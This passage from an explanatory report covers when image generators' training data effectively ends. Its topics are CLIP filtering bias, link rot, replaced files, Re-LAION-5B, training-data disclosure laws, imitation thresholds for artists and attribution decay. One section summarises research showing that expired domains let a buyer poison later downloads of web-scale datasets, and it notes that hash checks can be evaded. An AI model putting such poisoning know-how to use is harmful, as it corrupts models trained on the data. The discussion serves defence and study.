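In the table above, the basic filter kept between 20% and 29% of each year's pairs, with no steady trend. By contrast, Garg and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence that two filters using CLIP kept proportionally more of the older pairs. One was based on CLIP scores, and the other was "Bestpool", the combination of methods behind DataComp-1B.

One likely reason is that OpenAI trained CLIP on data up to 2020, so its scores probably disadvantage objects and names that became known later. If someone had assembled a new dataset in 2024 and filtered it with OpenAI's original CLIP, Pell's pictures would have been online in time, but the filter could easily have discarded those captioned with little more than his name.

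This is a hypothesis, since Garg and colleagues measured the bias but did not test its cause, and other causes are possible. They noticed that older pictures more often show an object centred on a white background, while newer ones more often show things in ordinary surroundings. CLIP may match the first kind to captions more easily. Bestpool also selects for resemblance to the images in ImageNet, a dataset that dates from 2009. Old links that still work may also belong to better-maintained websites, which could have better alt-text.

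Hong and colleagues found the opposite in their audit, where newer addresses passed their CLIP filter slightly more often than older ones. They audited only the smallest version of CommonPool, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other, but the difference is a reason not to assume that CLIP filtering always has the same age bias.

The effect on trained models is also unclear. When Garg and colleagues trained models on all the years at once, those trained on Bestpool data did about 6% better on standard tests than those trained on basic data, but over 5% worse at matching dated pictures to their captions. But when they updated a model each year by training it on the new pairs together with all the older ones, it averaged 68.5 on pairs from the newest year with Bestpool data and 55.5 with basic data. In that case, the benefit of cleaner data seems to have outweighed the loss of any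 recent material the filter removed.

For LAION-5B, any effect of this kind was probably modest. LAION filtered the pairs with CLIP models from the same period, and its newest pictures were only about a year newer than CLIP's training data. The gap grows if developers keep using an old filter on new crawls.

*TiC-LM* (2025) introduced a collection of web text sorted by month, covering more than ten years of Common Crawl. It left out a standard quality filter because the filter was trained on all the months together, so knowledge of later months would have influenced which older pages were kept.

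### Whether the date makes a difference to a model

Garg and colleagues tested whether the pictures and words of 2022 differed enough from those of 2016 for a later cutoff to matter. They compared OpenAI's CLIP models with newer models from the open-source project OpenCLIP, which were trained on datasets such as LAION-5B and DataComp, with data up to 2022.

The researchers took samples of 4,000 pairs from each year and had the models match pictures to captions. OpenAI's models lost about 8% in accuracy compared with the newer ones on pairs from 2021 and 2022, but not on pairs from 2014 to 2016. The drop did not appear on the standard tests, ImageNet and its variants, where OpenAI's models were, if anything, slightly more robust.

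The OpenCLIP models may have had an unfair advantage, because their training data and the test pairs both came from Common Crawl and might have overlapped. Garg and colleagues trained similar models with the overlapping pairs removed, and the pattern stayed the same. The OpenAI models still differ from the OpenCLIP models in more than their dates, because OpenAI used its own method to choose training pairs. That could explain a constant gap between the two groups, but a gap that opens in the later years is harder to explain without the difference in dates.

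The size of the gap depended heavily on the subject:

- On captions that mention "covid", which all date from after 2019, it was much wider than on the test as a whole.
- On pictures from Flickr, there was hardly any gap.
- When the task was to sort pictures into ImageNet's categories, the average drop was about 1%. For motor vehicles it was larger, 4% according to the paper's main text and 7% according to its appendix.

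An old model mostly has trouble with things that are new or have changed, and with the words for them. A 2022 Flickr photograph of a beach looks much like one from 2012, and people describe both in the same words.

For art styles, this suggests that a model would imitate a new artist more easily if he works in an established style than if he works in a new one. Suppose Pell paints misty harbours in a loose Impressionist manner. The training data of a model from 2021 include plenty of misty harbours and Impressionist paintings, so a user who describes his work in those words may get something close to it. Using his name wouldn't help, because the model has nothing to connect it to, just as a model trained on data from 2018 had nothing to connect "covid" to. If Pell instead works in a style that hardly existed before 2023, and that people describe with a term coined since, the description may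 fail as well.

The 8% does not measure how badly image generators imitate recent artists. Garg and colleagues had no test for art or for artists' names, and their models match existing pictures to captions, whereas a generator produces new pictures. An average over the whole web is also a poor guide to one painter. A model could score well on 2022's beaches, cars and face masks without having seen any of Pell's work, or score badly on all of them and still imitate Varden.

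### Why the effective cutoff comes before the nominal one

After an artist's first upload, several delays occur before a dataset contains enough of her work. Crawlers take time to find a new page. Image generators that search the web for pictures have the same problem. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026) notes that images of something very new may not be in the search index yet, and that a search for a football club's new kit also returns last season's. Most of the pairs that the crawler finds are then filtered out, and the rest accumulate slowly.

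A simple calculation shows how these delays add up. Suppose an artist begins posting at time $s$, and $r$ new pairs with her name appear online each year. The crawler finds each one after a delay of $d$ years, and the filters keep a share $k$ of them. By the nominal cutoff $T$, the dataset contains

$$N = r\,k\,(T-d-s)$$

pairs of hers. If a model needs $n$ pairs to learn her style, the latest date at which she could have started is

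$$s^{*}=T-d-\frac{n}{r\,k}$$

This is the effective cutoff for artists who post at that rate. As an example, consider a nominal cutoff at the end of 2021, a delay of one year, 100 new pairs a year, the 12% that LAION kept on average, and a model that needs 50 pairs. All of these numbers except the 12% are invented. Then $n/(rk)$ is about 4.2 years, and the effective cutoff falls around the end of October 2016, more than five years before the nominal one. For an artist with 1,000 new pairs a year, counting copies on other people's sites, it falls around July 2020.

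In reality, the rate isn't constant. Most artists start with a small audience, and few other sites repost their work in the first years, which makes the effective cutoff earlier. If CLIP filters give lower scores to unfamiliar names, $k$ is below 12% for newcomers, which makes the cutoff earlier still.

Text data also leans towards the past. Cheng and colleagues found that although RedPajama's training data includes a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in it are older versions, most of them from Common Crawl. The effect may be weaker in one respect for image-text pairs. Old and new versions of an article give different facts about the same subject, but old pictures of Varden's work don't contradict pictures of Pell's, although they greatly outnumber them.

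### Measuring the cutoff of a finished model

Researchers can estimate a language model's cutoff without access to its training data by asking it about events from successive months and noting where the answers get worse. *LLMLagBench* puts the cutoff of DeepSeek-R1-0528 at July 2024, although DeepSeek stated none. For many models it finds two dates. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 are February 2023 and December 2024, against a stated cutoff of January 2025. One would expect an early drop and a later one if a model's knowledge of recent events became thinner well before it stopped.

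Nobody seems to have published a comparable test for image generators. The nearest recent work, *TempViz* (2026), had people judge whether five text-to-image models follow instructions about time in a prompt, not how recent the models' training data is. In principle, one could ask a generator for cars, film posters or phones that came out in successive months, and see when the pictures stop resembling the real thing. Phones would suit this test because they have known release dates and distinctive shapes, and pictures of a new one spread across the web within a week. Artists would be harder to test because a style has no release date or single correct picture, and a poor imitation could mean that the training data contained none of the artist's work, too little of it, or only copies without the artist's name.

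## Why it is hard to establish what a model was trained on

Tests on a finished generator can't show why it imitates an artist poorly, and for most commercial models, outsiders can't check whether the training data included the artist's pictures. For the early versions of Stable Diffusion, they can search LAION's table, but it lists only what the developers tried to download, not what they received.

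### A fixed list of changing pictures

The addresses and captions in LAION's table don't change, but websites can remove or replace the pictures, so a developer who downloads LAION-5B in 2026 gets a different dataset from one who downloaded it in April 2022. A late download can contain pictures newer than the dataset. If the gallery uses the address `current-show.jpg` for every exhibition, a download in 2026 might return one of Joram Pell's paintings with a caption from 2021 that names Ilse Varden. This mismatch would not help a model connect Pell's style with his name, and it would slightly confuse what the model learns about Varden's name, so downloading an old list again is not a substitute for a new crawl.

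### How many links still work

Link rot is the gradual failure of recorded web addresses. *Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets* (2023) examined 24 datasets with more than 270 million addresses in total and found that over 20% of the content was gone.

Estimates of how many LAION images can still be retrieved vary. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found about 10% of its LAION-5B links dead. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) looked for LAION images whose captions mention particular people or art styles, and retrieved 74% on average. The two samples differ too much to work out from these figures how fast LAION's links are failing.

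*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports that 98.3 million of the 128 million images in one version of CommonPool, or 77%, were still accessible. Gadre and colleagues had built the pool only from images they could download, so the other 23% became inaccessible in less than three years.

The most recent figures are from Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*. By 3 April 2026 they had tried 371.8 million addresses from DataComp, with these results (the last row is what remains after subtracting the others):

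| Result | Addresses (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| File downloaded | 282.9 | 76.1% |
| Server refused access | 24.0 | 6.5% |
| File not found | 23.6 | 6.4% |
| Domain name not found | 10.9 | 2.9% |
| Other failures | 30.4 | 8.2% |

Refused downloads were as common as missing files. A site that blocks automated downloads may still show the picture to human visitors, so a failed link does not always mean that the picture has disappeared.

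Developers may also discard images that download successfully. Oh and colleagues discarded 129.8 million images whose shorter side was under 256 pixels, and ended up with usable images from only 39.6% of the addresses they tried. Another developer might accept smaller images, so two developers who download the same list on the same day can still train on different data.

Older addresses have also had longer to fail. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which introduces a dataset of German academic web pages, reports that in August 2026, 75% of the pages crawled in June 2025 were still available, compared with 19% of those crawled in February 2013. Pages seem to disappear more slowly on the web in general. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study that found 38% of web pages from 2013 inaccessible a decade later. The Archive calculates that its Wayback Machine,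 which stores copies of web pages, has preserved about 15% of the pages that Pew found inaccessible.

These figures are for pages, not images. If images follow the same pattern, someone who downloads LAION-5B today will miss a larger share of the pictures that Varden's galleries posted in 2012 than of those they posted in 2020. Recent pictures would then make up more of the download than of the original dataset, even though the date of LAION's last crawl has not changed.

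### Replaced files and expired domains

A web address that still works may return a different file. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compared the original images from a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million image-text pairs, with a new download from 2023. Of the original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of the files were identical to the originals. Some of the other 1.8 million files still show the same picture, because resizing an image or saving it in another format also changes the file.

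Nobody had kept the original LAION-400M files, so the researchers compared each image's old and new CLIP embeddings and counted the image as modified if the cosine similarity between the two was below 0.99. They counted 175 million modified images by April 2022, about 43% of the dataset, and 183 million by August. The threshold is strict, so it also catches trivial changes. The count rose by only 8 million over those four months, which suggests that much of the April figure came from differences in how the images were processed, not from websites replacing their pictures.

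Domain names are a separate problem because website owners only rent them. If an owner stops paying, anyone can register the domain and decide what its old image addresses return. Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, or nearly 3 million, were on expired domains, as were 0.29% of those in the English part of LAION-5B.

A new owner can affect only people who download the dataset after the purchase. To find out whether anyone did, the researchers bought several expired domains for each of ten datasets, answered every request with "not found", and logged the requests. They recorded more than 800 downloads in six months. A malicious owner could have tampered with all of them. The researchers looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none, although one domain had gone to a reseller who returned an advertisement for every image. If the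 same happened to Varden's site, people who downloaded the dataset later would receive advertisements captioned with her name.

Carlini and colleagues recommended file hashes, like those in CommonPool's table, as a remedy. The download program hashes each file it receives and discards any file whose hash doesn't match the published one. LAION has since published hashes for its datasets, and the usual download program, img2dataset, can optionally check them.

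An exact check also rejects images with harmless changes. For Conceptual Captions, it would discard about 62% of the images still online. Checking perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes a picture, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a picture to pass this check too.

Hashes of LAION-5B's images can't establish which images Stable Diffusion's developers received in 2022, because LAION computed the hashes only in early 2023. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* required images known to be in Stable Diffusion's training set, but acknowledges that a listed address doesn't guarantee that an image was included. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) concludes that link rot makes it impossible to reproduce LAION-5B in full.

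### From LAION-5B to Re-LAION-5B

LAION has also changed the list itself. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 links in LAION-5B led to known or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset the same day. On 30 August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a version with 2,236 links to suspected material removed, including Thiel's 1,008.

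Nobody at LAION had to open the suspected images. Child protection organisations keep hashes of abuse images they have already identified, and LAION had computed hashes of its own because of the research on expired domains. The matching, as LAION describes it, went as follows:

1. The Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied about 16.2 million hashes of images and web addresses. Thiel supplied another 3,114.
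2. LAION compared these with the hashes of its own images and addresses.
3. It deleted every row that matched.

The Canadian list matched 1,129 links, the Internet Watch Foundation's 18 and Thiel's 1,714. These add up to more than the total of 2,236 matched links, presumably because some links matched more than one list. LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit on links to material known to these organisations, since many of the links were probably dead by then. Hash matching can't find abuse images that the organisations had not yet identified, and an exact hash misses a known image if someone has altered the file.

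LAION therefore made much larger cuts as a precaution, using keywords and an automated estimate of how likely each image was to be unsafe. This removed about 65 million pairs from one version of Re-LAION-5B and 176 million from a stricter one. Human Rights Watch had also reported links to pictures that might reveal private information about children, and LAION removed those too. In its announcement, LAION gives a total of 5.53 billion remaining pairs, fewer than these cuts alone would leave, and doesn't explain the difference.

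Re-LAION-5B came out in 2024, a year after Pell put his first work online. But LAION added no new image-text pairs, so the dataset has the same nominal cutoff as the original LAION-5B.

### What an artist can learn from searching an index

Anyone could once search LAION-5B on a public website. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* notes that the site is no longer accessible, though the code is available for running searches on one's own computer. Suppose Varden finds someone to do this for her, and 400 rows contain her name. She learns the addresses LAION listed, the websites they belong to and the captions.

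An artist who finds 400 pictures with her name in the captions can't tell from the captions how many show her work. Some may be photographs of the gallery, or of another artist's work in the same show. Verma and colleagues found that, on average, only 60% of the images whose captions mention a person or art style show that person or style.

The count can also be far too low. The same researchers found 19 images for the painter Gustav Adolf Mossa under his full name, but 15,850 under "Mossa". For the actor Thandiwe Newton, they found 172 under that spelling and 12,177 under "Thandie Newton". A search for a name also misses every picture whose caption omits it, such as the print of *Harbour at Dusk* sold as "blue wall art".

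Even if a row shows the right painting, Varden can't tell whether a particular model learned from it. The link may have been dead when the developer tried it, or a filter may have excluded the picture. And if she finds nothing, that tells her only about models trained on this dataset alone. Pell would expect to find nothing in LAION-5B, but most newer commercial generators have no public index in which he could look. (Researchers have also tried to trace generated images back to the training pictures behind them, which the next section covers.)

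Varden has few options if she wants her pictures removed. In its FAQ, LAION argues that its datasets contain no images, so there is nothing to remove, and that European and German research exemptions allow it to use copyrighted works. A German lawsuit has tested the second claim. LAION accepts requests about personal data, but says that a name in the alt-text doesn't count as personal data if the picture doesn't show the person. By that reasoning, Varden could ask LAION to remove a portrait photograph of herself, but probably not *Harbour at Dusk*.

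A successful removal request covers only the data LAION controls and its future releases. Older copies of the list still circulate on file-sharing networks. Taking the picture off the website prevents more future downloads, because the address then fails for everyone who still has the list, but copies on other websites remain available.

Removing Varden's pictures from the gallery's website or their entries from LAION's table doesn't change an existing model, because a trained generator doesn't use either one. Stable Diffusion would imitate Varden as well after the removal as before. To change that, the developer would have to alter the model or train a new one without her pictures.

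### What the law requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary.

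Providers choose a size range for each type of data, such as text or images, and describe the content, for example as photography or visual artworks. They must also name their data sources in some detail. According to ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?*, they must give the latest date on which they acquired or collected training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a provider who trains a model further on new data should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

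An acquisition date can mislead when a dataset consists of web addresses. If a developer downloads LAION-5B's images in 2026, the acquisition date is 2026, although LAION probably took the addresses from crawls made in 2021 or earlier. The wording seems to allow the developer to report 2026, and Pell might then wrongly conclude that the data was recent enough to include him.

California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose more about dates. It has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems, free or paid, released since the start of 2022 (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). Developers must post documentation about their training data on their websites. According to ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, this must include when the data was collected, a notice if collection is ongoing, and the dates when the developer first used the datasets.

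Both laws require developers to disclose collection dates, but the EU requires only the latest date, while California requires the whole period. Neither requires a list of works or artists. If a developer reports that it stopped collecting in 2021, Pell knows why the model doesn't recognise his name. Varden can't find out from either disclosure whether her paintings are in the data, because a dataset collected from 2014 to 2021 could contain a thousand of them or none.

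### The dispute over AB 412

A second Californian bill, AB 412, would have let artists ask developers whether they had used their works. State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2025. The final version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026), covered works registered with the US Copyright Office, so Varden would first have had to register *Harbour at Dusk*. She could then have sent the registration number to a developer. The developer would have had 30 days to search its training data and records, including for resized or cropped copies, and to send her a list of any of her works it had used. The list would not have had to include collection dates.

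If the developer failed to answer, she could have sued for $1,000 per violation or her actual losses, whichever was greater, after giving the developer another 30 days to comply. Each day of delay would have counted as a separate violation.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) points out that, without the bill, artists can find out whether a developer used a specific work only by suing, which many can't afford. To win a copyright case, they must also show that the developer copied the work or had access to it, and similarity between two pictures isn't enough. At a Senate hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Bauer-Kahan argued that copyright owners have a right to know whether developers use their work, and stressed that the bill didn't regulate whether or how anyone could train a model. The Concept Art Association, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that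 developers would benefit too, because they could reassure artists whose work they had not used.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, considered the task impossible. In a letter about an earlier version of the bill, EFF (2026) argued that developers can't search copyright registrations automatically, that photographers often register pictures in groups with little information about each one, and that one image on Flickr may be registered while the next is not. It also warned that the cost would fall hardest on independent developers who modify existing models, and noted that copyright owners had already filed more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies in the United States without such a law. A coalition of other opponents objected that the bill would expose confidential information, add to AB 2013 before that law had had time to work, and lead to enormous penalties.

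The final version required the artist to supply the registration numbers, which answered part of EFF's objection because developers would not have to work out who owned every picture. Searching for exact copies is also feasible, since LAION compared billions of its own hashes with a list of 16 million. Finding cropped or resized copies is harder and less reliable. A developer who had deleted the images after training and kept only their web addresses would have had little to search, and the file now at an address might not be the one used in training.

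Opponents also argued that federal copyright law overrides such a state law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought the bill would probably survive the Copyright Act's explicit ban on state rights equivalent to copyright, because it neither prohibited training nor required payment. The committee was less certain whether a court might find that the bill conflicted with the Act's wider purposes.

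The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*, and two Senate committees approved it in June 2026. On 13 August 2026, another committee held the bill without sending it to the full Senate for a vote. The 2025–2026 session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill. Even if AB 412 had passed, it might not have helped Varden with a generator trained only on LAION's data, because it exempted models trained exclusively on datasets that are free to the public.

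## How many images a model needs to imitate an artist

Suppose that 240 of the 400 rows with Ilse Varden's name show her paintings, in line with the 60% average. Whether a model can then imitate her by name depends on the imitation threshold, the number of training images it needs to do so. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) estimates this threshold for four generators. It revises their 2024 paper on van Gogh, and some of the numbers have changed a lot. By the 2024 estimates, 240 images would be enough for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but by the 2025 estimates, that depends on whether Varden counts as a modern or a classical painter.

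### The ideal experiment

To find the threshold directly, a developer would train the same model many times on the same data, changing only the number of Varden's images. Let $M_k$ be the model trained with $k$ of them, $p$ a prompt that names her, and $I$ a test that gives 1 if her style is recognisable in the results and 0 if it isn't. The imitation threshold is

$$k^{*}=\min\{k : I(M_k(p))=1\}$$

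or the smallest number of images with which her style becomes recognisable.

If extra images never make the imitation worse, the developer can find the threshold by testing the middle of the range, discarding the half that can't contain the threshold, and repeating. For an artist with 100,000 images this takes 16 or 17 rounds, since $\log_2 100{,}000\approx 16.6$. Each round requires training a new model. Training Stable Diffusion reportedly cost 600,000 dollars, so at that price the experiment would cost about 10 million dollars for a single artist.

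### Estimating the threshold from finished models

Verma and colleagues avoided this expense by using models that already existed. Instead of giving one artist different numbers of images, they compared artists who happen to have different numbers. They chose 400 "classical" artists from WikiArt, in styles from Baroque to Impressionism and Cubism, and 400 "modern" ones, in styles such as Expressionism, Surrealism and Pop Art. They then proceeded as follows:

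1. They searched the dataset's captions for each artist's name and tried to download the matching images, up to 100,000 per artist.
2. They removed pictures that weren't art, and then art by other people, which they detected by comparing each picture with the artist's works on WikiArt. The number of pictures left is the artist's count.
3. They generated 1,000 images per artist, 200 for each of five prompts, such as "A painting in the style of X" and "A sketch in the style of X".
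4. They calculated an imitation score, the average cosine similarity between the generated images and the ten training images most similar to them.
5. They sorted the artists by count and ran a change-detection algorithm, which looks for points where the average score shifts markedly. They took the first such point as the threshold.

Suppose artists with 10, 40, 90 and 150 images score 0.21, 0.19, 0.22 and 0.20, while artists with 220, 300 and 900 images score 0.41, 0.45 and 0.43. The algorithm would put the threshold between 150 and 220. Real scores are much noisier, and such an algorithm will often detect a sudden change even if the scores rise gradually. The 2024 version found later jumps, including one at 4,821 images for modern artists in Stable Diffusion 1.5, so imitation can keep improving well beyond the threshold.

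Ordinary CLIP embeddings are a poor choice for step 4 because they mostly reflect what a picture shows, so a photograph of a harbour may score as more similar to *Harbour at Dusk* than Varden's own portraits do. The researchers instead used a model that Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* to give similar embeddings to pictures in the same style. The model usually separates two artists' work, but it failed to separate Kitagawa Utamaro's prints from Tsukioka Yoshitoshi's. On this measure, artists with almost no training images scored about 0.2 and the best-imitated artists scored up to 0.76, so a score of 0.2 is no evidence of imitation.

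### The 2024 and 2025 estimates

These are the thresholds for art in both versions, in images per artist:

| Model | Training data | Classical, 2024 | Classical, 2025 | Modern, 2024 | Modern, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | English part of LAION-5B | 112 | 304 | 198 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | English part of LAION-5B | 112 | 302 | 198 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 185 | 330 | 241 | 292 |
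| Earlier latent diffusion model | LAION-400M | not tested | 416 | not tested | 412 |

The 2024 version gave an overall range of 200 to 600 images and concluded that models can't imitate anything that appears fewer than 200 times, but five of its six estimates for art are below 200. The revised range, 200 to 700, matches the revised estimates, which run from 208 for modern artists to 626 for celebrities' faces.

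The estimate for classical artists with Stable Diffusion 1.1 nearly tripled, from 112 images in the 2024 version to 304 in 2025. The 2024 version found two jumps, at 112 and 391 images, and used the first. In 2025, Verma and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times on random subsets of the artists and averaged the results. The new average lies between the two jumps, perhaps because many of the subsets didn't show the earlier one.

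The new estimates look more precise than they are. The table in the 2025 paper gives the classical threshold as 304 ± 2, but the ± is a standard error, which describes the average of 1,000 runs and not the spread between them. For celebrities, the same table gives 399 ± 3, while a figure in the paper gives 399 ± 85. The two are consistent if 85 is the spread, since

$$\frac{85}{\sqrt{1000}}\approx 2.7$$

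By the same arithmetic, the spread around the classical threshold of 304 is roughly 60. Varden's 240 images are only about one spread below it, which is too close to say with confidence that a model couldn't imitate her.

In the revised paper, Verma and colleagues also came closer to the ideal experiment by training models on concepts missing from the original data, using numbers of images above and below the estimated threshold. The thresholds they found differed from the estimates by at most 10%.

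A larger dataset doesn't seem to raise the number of images a model needs to imitate an artist. The threshold for classical artists is about one image in a million for the model trained on LAION-400M and about one in 7.6 million for Stable Diffusion 1.1, so the number of images matters, not just their share of the dataset.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 has higher thresholds for art than 1.1 and 1.5. The 2024 version attributes this to the model's text encoder, which comes from OpenCLIP, whereas the earlier models use OpenAI's. As evidence, it gives thresholds for politicians' faces, which were between 234 and 252 in all five models of the 1.x series and 369 in 2.1. But those five models also share their training data, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the encoder and the data. The encoder probably does matter, as the next section shows with the illustrator Greg Rutkowski.

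### Assumptions, checks and outliers

The method assumes that a model will imitate two artists equally well if they have the same number of images. To check this, the 2024 version compared artists whose image counts differed by fewer than 10. The average difference in their scores was −0.0088 for classical artists and −0.0013 for modern ones. These averages are weak evidence for the assumption, because large differences in opposite directions cancel out. The method estimates a threshold for the whole group, and Verma and colleagues stress that it can't give one for a single artist, even van Gogh.

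They also assume that other artists' pictures don't affect an artist's score, on the grounds that the style-embedding model can tell artists apart. But the generator may not learn each style separately, even though the embedding model can distinguish them. It may need fewer images to imitate a painter who works much like many others than one whose style is unusual.

Some images are more useful than others for learning a style, but the method counts them all equally. The 2024 version reports signs of this with faces. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the threshold was 234 images for politicians and 364 for celebrities. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians had about twice as many pictures showing them alone as celebrities did. For a painter, the equivalent of a group photograph would be a picture of a gallery wall with several artists' work.

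Link rot probably makes the counts too low. The researchers could retrieve only 74% of the matching images, and for artists with fewer than 100,000 matches they counted only the images they retrieved. If Stable Diffusion's developers received all the matching images in 2022, a measured threshold of 208 corresponds to about 281 images in training. But the counts also include images outside the aesthetic subset, and those images played a smaller part in Stable Diffusion's training.

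In the 2024 version, one art expert checked the results for art by rating five generated images for each of 20 styles. Ten of the styles were below the estimated threshold and ten were above it. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the imitation scores, and they matched the threshold in 19 of 20 cases. This is good evidence that the score measures something people recognise as style, but weaker evidence for the threshold's exact value. If the ten artists below it had a handful of images each and the ten above had thousands, thresholds of 112 and 304 would match the ratings equally well.

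Some artists had high scores despite very low counts, and most of them, like Gustav Adolf Mossa, had another name. Wilhelm von Kaulbach, for example, had 81 images under his full name and 978 as "Von Kaulbach". Images under one form of a name can help a model imitate the artist when prompted with another, because the text encoder may give both forms nearly the same embedding. The embeddings of "Thandiwe Newton" and "Thandie Newton" have a cosine similarity of 0.96. An artist who wants to know whether she is above the threshold would therefore need to search for every form of her name.

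Some people also had low scores despite having many images. The dataset has 706 pictures of Cacee Cobb, an American celebrity, but only 6 show her alone, which may make it hard for the model to connect her name with the right face.

### A worked example

The thresholds can be used to estimate how early an artist had to start. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 600 images with a painter's name in the alt-text appear on the web each year. If 12% of them survive LAION's filtering (11.7% before rounding) and 60% of those show the painter's work, the dataset gains

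$$600\times 0.117\times 0.6\approx 42$$

usable images a year. At that rate, the painter reaches the 2024 threshold for modern artists, 198, after about 4.7 years.

Now take a snapshot of the web that ends in December 2021. A painter who began in January 2015 has about 295 usable images in it, and one who began in January 2020 has about 84. The table shows how much the result depends on the threshold:

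| Threshold | Years needed | Latest start | Began in 2015 | Began in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 (classical, Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024) | 2.7 | May 2019 | reached | missed |
| 198 (modern, Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024) | 4.7 | April 2017 | reached | missed |
| 212 (modern, Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2025) | 5.0 | December 2016 | reached | missed |
| 302 (classical, Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2025) | 7.2 | October 2014 | missed | missed |

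The painter who began in 2020 falls short of even the lowest threshold. To reach 198 in two years, she would need about 1,400 new images a year. The painter who began in 2015 falls short of the highest threshold by 7 images, which is well within the uncertainty of the estimate.

The example assumes that new images appear at a constant rate and that the crawler finds each one immediately. A one-year delay would reduce each painter's total by 42 images, and a slow start would reduce it further.

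### How many artists generators can imitate

*Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (Casper, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested what proportion of artists a generator can imitate, without counting their training images. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion to imitate 70 professional digital artists and used CLIP to identify the artist from each image. CLIP was right 81% of the time on average, compared with 1.4% for random guessing.

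Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, reached a much lower figure, finding potential copying of style for 20.2% of 372 artists from WikiArt. They built classifiers to recognise the artists by their work, then applied them to images generated from prompts naming those artists.

The 81% is how often CLIP identified the right artist, while the 20.2% is a share of artists. CLIP can pick the right artist from a list even if the resemblance is slight, because the image only has to be closer to that name than to the others. It can also go by an artist's usual subjects, so it might match a generated dragon to the one dragon painter on the list. Early Stable Diffusion models use CLIP's text encoder, so if CLIP hasn't learned an artist's name, the artist is harder for the generator to imitate and harder for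 the test to detect. Both studies are also too old to show how well the generators of 2026 imitate artists.

Somepalli and colleagues also intended their style embeddings to be used to search the training data for the pictures closest in style to a generated image. A close match to an artist's work does not prove that the generator drew on it, because the generator may produce the same picture without that work.

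### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested how a generated image would have looked if one picture, all pictures of one person, or all works by one artist had been left out of the training data. They kept everything else the same, including the random noise from which the image starts.

For a generated image $y$, let $y_i$ be the image the model would have made without artist $i$. The researchers define the counterfactual radius as

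$$R(y)=\max_i d(y,y_i)$$

where $d$ is a measure of how much two images differ. If the radius is small, removing any one artist leaves the image nearly unchanged, so nobody can attribute it to a single artist. The researchers measured the difference both pixel by pixel and with embeddings.

Computing the radius would ordinarily require training a new model for every artist. The researchers instead used the method from *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024). They trained a group of smaller diffusion models, each on part of the data, and averaged their predictions at every denoising step. To remove an artist, they dropped the models trained on that artist's work.

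Four models, for example, can be paired in six ways, so six artists can each have a different pair. If models 1 and 2 train on Varden's pictures, dropping both removes her influence completely. Each of the other five artists still has at least one model among 3 and 4, because no two artists share the same pair. Twelve models with six for each artist would give 924 combinations, enough for the 744 artists in one of the experiments.

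Dai and Gifford built 24 such ensembles from seven image collections, with between 256 and 162,770 training images. The more images an ensemble was trained on, the smaller the average radius, a trend they call attribution decay. One ensemble, trained on 1,336 artworks, generated an image whose closest match was a painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing all of Campin's work changed the image considerably. Another ensemble, trained on 50,000 artworks, generated an image whose closest match was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of his work left the image largely unchanged.

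They also checked some simpler explanations. Removing one artist among thousands takes away a smaller share of the data than removing one among ten, which might be the only reason larger ensembles change less. To test this, they divided a collection of handwritten digits into 96 parts and varied the total number of images, so that each removal took away the same proportion. The decay remained, and it also appeared when they trained 1,282 ordinary models from scratch on small sets of digits, leaving one picture out of each counterfactual model's training set.

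Large image collections seem to contain the same useful features many times over. A model can learn about reflections, masts and evening light from a harbour painting, but it can also learn about them from thousands of other pictures.

This makes tracing by similarity unreliable. Suppose a search matches a generated harbour to Varden. If the generator makes much the same harbour after losing all her work, and the search still points to her, the original match can't have been right. The researchers count such cases, allowing for the fact that a match can also change for unrelated reasons:

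$$\text{false attribution rate}\approx\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

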